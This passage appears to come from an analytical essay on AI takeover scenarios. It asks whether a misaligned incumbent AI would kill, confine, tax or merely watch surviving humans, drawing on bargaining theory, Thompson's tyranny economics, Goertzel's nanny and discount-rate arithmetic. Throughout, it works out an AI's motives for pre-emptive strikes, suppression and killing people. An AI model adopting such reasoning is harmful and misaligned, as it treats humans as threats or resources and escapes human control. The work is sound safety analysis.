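Secrecy also makes the incumbent more likely to attack people who have done nothing. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, not from economic growth. If an enemy could see every such investment, nobody would make one, because it would provoke an attack before the weapons were ready. If investments can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to finish a weapon before its enemy finds out. The enemy knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq largely over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

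An incumbent could make the same mistake far more often, because each mistake would use so little of its resources. Suppose it notices a grain store that gives off too much heat. There is a one-in-a-million chance that the store hides an AI project, and such a project would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the incumbent, so the risk of ruin is one in a billion. Bombing the store would use far less than a billionth of a mature incumbent's resources, so an incumbent that didn't care about the villagers would bomb it. If it bombed a million such stores, about 999,999 of them would have hidden no AI project.

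The villagers might therefore be safer with a guard in the grain store than without one. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away the source of its new strength. The villagers could hand over every chip they dug up, or invite the ruling AI to run the dam. They would lose any hope of overthrowing it, but it might then leave their homes standing.

### When keeping watch is the expensive part

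Powell also describes a reason to attack that doesn't depend on the enemy getting stronger. A state that wants to deter an attack has to keep paying for its army, but if it fights and wins, it can spend that money on something else. If the two sides together spend 6% of their resources on arms every year, and a war would permanently destroy 5%, at least one of them would do better to fight, provided it is patient enough.

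Powell's example is a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the expense of doing so indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, Americans might have a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment they could choose.

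This reasoning gives even a perfectly secure incumbent a motive for killing people. It might be certain that its guards would stop every rival AI and still want to free up the resources they use. Soares's question about leaving clever antagonists in the rear is partly about the resources needed to guard against them.

The incumbent has a strong motive to kill everyone only if doing so would let it dismiss the guards. Eisenhower's America could have dismissed much of its army after destroying its one great enemy, but the incumbent might still want to watch the Earth for other intelligent species and its own successors for disloyalty. If the guards also ran power stations, as Shulman suggests, it would have to find other machines to run them. Killing the villagers would save only the *extra* guarding they require, which could be close to nothing. But a completely indifferent AI would need only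 a saving larger than *c*, which could also be close to nothing.

### Five grades of suppression

So far the choice has been between guarding people and killing them, but the incumbent has other options.

| Grade | What the incumbent does | What the survivors could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Steps in only to stop an attack or a nearly finished rival AI | Almost all industry, including chips |
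| Banning AI research | Stops advanced chips and large training runs | Steel, medicine, spacecraft and simple computers |
| Capping industry | Destroys any factory or power station above a set size | Farms, workshops and small dams |
| Confinement | Holds people in one place and controls what enters it | Whatever the incumbent supplies |
| Killing | Leaves no survivors | Nothing |

The "gatekeeper", an AI that people might build on purpose, shows what the milder grades of suppression could look like. The Future of Life Institute's *Summary of 12 AI Aftermath Scenarios* describes this proposal, from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, as a superintelligence whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent another superintelligence. It would have no reason to close a steelworks unless someone was using it to hide a data center.

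The AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined a more intrusive guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). This AI would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, connected to surveillance systems all over the world, and in control of a huge force of robots. It would help abolish disease and scarcity, and would prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its goals. Goertzel wanted it to give people time to learn how to create superintelligence safely, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In a 2012 article, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, he also considered a version that would hold off superintelligence forever.

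When critics asked how the nanny would notice someone building a smarter AI, Goertzel told them to imagine a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison is more reassuring about human engineers working alone than about engineers who already have an AI to help them. Goertzel also gives the nanny a strong inhibition against rapidly increasing its own intelligence, so a rival that escaped its notice could overtake it. An incumbent without this inhibition could keep improving, and so could make more mistakes without being overtaken.

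Goertzel's nanny was also supposed to avoid anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. An incumbent that had seized power would have no such rule. An order to prevent *any* threatening technology could cover rockets and fertiliser plants as well as AI. The gatekeeper's narrower goal would suit only an incumbent already safe from missiles.

The threat argument supports a harsher grade of suppression only if the extra safety outweighs the extra downsides. Suppose unsupervised survivors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the incumbent, and a well-policed ban on AI research would reduce that to one in a billion. Killing them could then remove only the remaining one-in-a-billion risk. Counting the whole one-in-a-thousand reduction as a benefit of killing them would be a mistake, because the ban would already have achieved nearly all of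 it. Soares invites this mistake by comparing killing people with building defences against whatever AI they might produce, since those defences would matter only if people were free to produce one.

A weak incumbent with few sensors might find that a ban on AI research still left a 1% risk, because people could hide chips in a warehouse. A cap on industry would be cruder but easier to enforce, since large power stations and chip plants are easy to see. If the incumbent also feared missiles, it might confine or kill people. A few decades later, with guards everywhere and its machines spread across the solar system, it would gain almost nothing from such harsh measures. The threat alone therefore supports severe measures early and mild ones later.

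The incumbent also has a reason not to start with the harshest grade of suppression, because it can move from a ban to killing at any time but can't undo the killing. If its lead is growing, waiting makes killing easier and gives it time to learn whether people are useful for anything.

### A ruler that lives off its subjects

The economist Henry Thompson thinks humans might be very useful to a superintelligence that rules them. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, revised in June 2026, he considers a misaligned superintelligence that has no rivals and rules people who can neither punish it nor escape. It wants zinc, which these people have.

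In each period, the AI can buy the zinc, tax it or steal it all. Buying is the worst option for the AI, because it has to pay. Stealing brings in the most at first, but people who have lost everything have no reason to mine much more, so the AI gets little in later periods. Taxing brings in a moderate amount every time. If *S* is what the AI gets from the first theft, *s* what it gets in each later period and *T* the yearly tax, it should tax rather than steal if

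δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where δ is how much it values the next period compared with this one. Suppose the first theft brings in 100 units, each later one 10, and taxation 40. Taxing is then better if the AI values next year at more than two-thirds as much as this year. At 90%, taxing for ever is worth 400 units and stealing only 190.

Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's account of why a settled dictator may treat people better than a passing bandit does. He thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might provide healthcare and education, even to people it enslaved, if that made them more productive. It might also commit to a fixed tax, since people invest more when they trust the ruler not to take everything.

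Such a ruler would want at least some human industry to survive. Under the earlier rule, the tax adds to *v*, and capping industry would reduce that revenue. But humans are never dangerous in Thompson's model. If they could use their mining income to build a rival AI, the ruler would have to weigh the tax against that risk. It would probably encourage mining and ban AI research, since the ban would protect both its revenue and its power.

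It is harder to say whether a superintelligence would want what humans produce. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is better spent operating. Thompson suggests that the AI could likewise design nanomachines and leave zinc production to humans.

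Keeping human workers makes sense if the AI has something better to do and can't easily make more workers, but not if the resources that support a person could support a better machine. Growing food for one person takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert a fifth of that would supply 2,000 watts, enough to run at least two humanoid robots at up to 1,000 watts each. Once two robots can produce more than one person, the AI gains by replacing the farm with solar panels.

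The tax also becomes less important as the AI gets richer. If the AI used all the sun's energy except the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and left that to humans, a 40% tax on human output would add less than half a billionth to its resources. That is less than Christiano's upper limit on the threat. Today's human economy uses about a hundredth of a percent as much energy as that sunlight provides, so taxing an economy of that size would add far less.

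Thompson's last case is an AI that will have only one chance to take from humans. The humans can threaten to produce no more than they need to survive, which would leave nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants their zinc enough, it will pay in advance. Thompson bases this on how people in west central Africa dealt with bandits before colonial rule. But bandits who didn't want ivory or rubber would not have paid for them, and an AI that doesn't want zinc will ignore the humans.

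Thompson acknowledges that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay the AI to do less harm, but it is hard to see what they would pay with. If the AI wants nothing they make, it won't take their output as a bribe or as a tax.

### Patience, impatience and having enough

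Thompson's result depends on the AI being patient, and he warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could backfire, because a short-sighted tyrant would take everything at once. But patience helps people only if they are worth something to the AI. If they are merely a nuisance, a patient AI has more reason to kill them than a short-sighted one does.

Suppose guarding the survivors takes 1 unit of resources a year forever, while killing them would take 50 units once. An AI that values each year's resources at 99% of the previous year's would count guarding as 100 units in total and prefer to kill them. At 95%, the total would be 20 units, and the AI would prefer to guard them.

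An impatient AI would also worry less about rebuilding, because the danger is so far away. If the villagers might produce a rival in 200 years, an AI that valued each year at 99% of the one before would count the loss at about 13% of its full size. At 95% it would count about 1/29,000 of it, and at 90% less than a billionth, so it would hardly care even if it expected the villagers' descendants to overthrow it.

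An AI with almost no reason to kill the villagers on purpose could still kill them as a side effect of its expansion. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI might lose a good deal, by its own standards, if it delayed expanding by a month to keep the Earth habitable. He also thinks impatient AIs are less likely to take over in the first place, because they care less about distant rewards and are more willing to make deals with humans.

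At the other extreme, an AI might want as many resources as possible over cosmic time and value a star a billion years from now as much as one today. It would make a great effort to reduce even a one-in-a-billion risk to the stars it could reach, and tiny yearly risks would add up over such a long time. Unless it valued humans at some share of everything it owned, it would have a strong reason to end the danger permanently.

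An AI might instead stop wanting more once it had enough. If it wanted a thousand data centres and a 99.9% chance of keeping them, it could easily tolerate a one-in-a-billion threat. It would also have no need to cover the Earth with solar panels, so the mountain community may have its best chance of rebuilding in peace under this kind of AI.

Humans would fare much worse if the AI instead tried to make its chance of keeping a thousand data centres *as high as possible*. Once it had the data centres, it would have no other use for its remaining resources, and could use them all to remove smaller and smaller risks. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips, which could go on checking for ever because it would never be completely certain that it had succeeded. The data-centre AI would close any human workshop if doing so improved its odds at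 all, even though its goal was modest.
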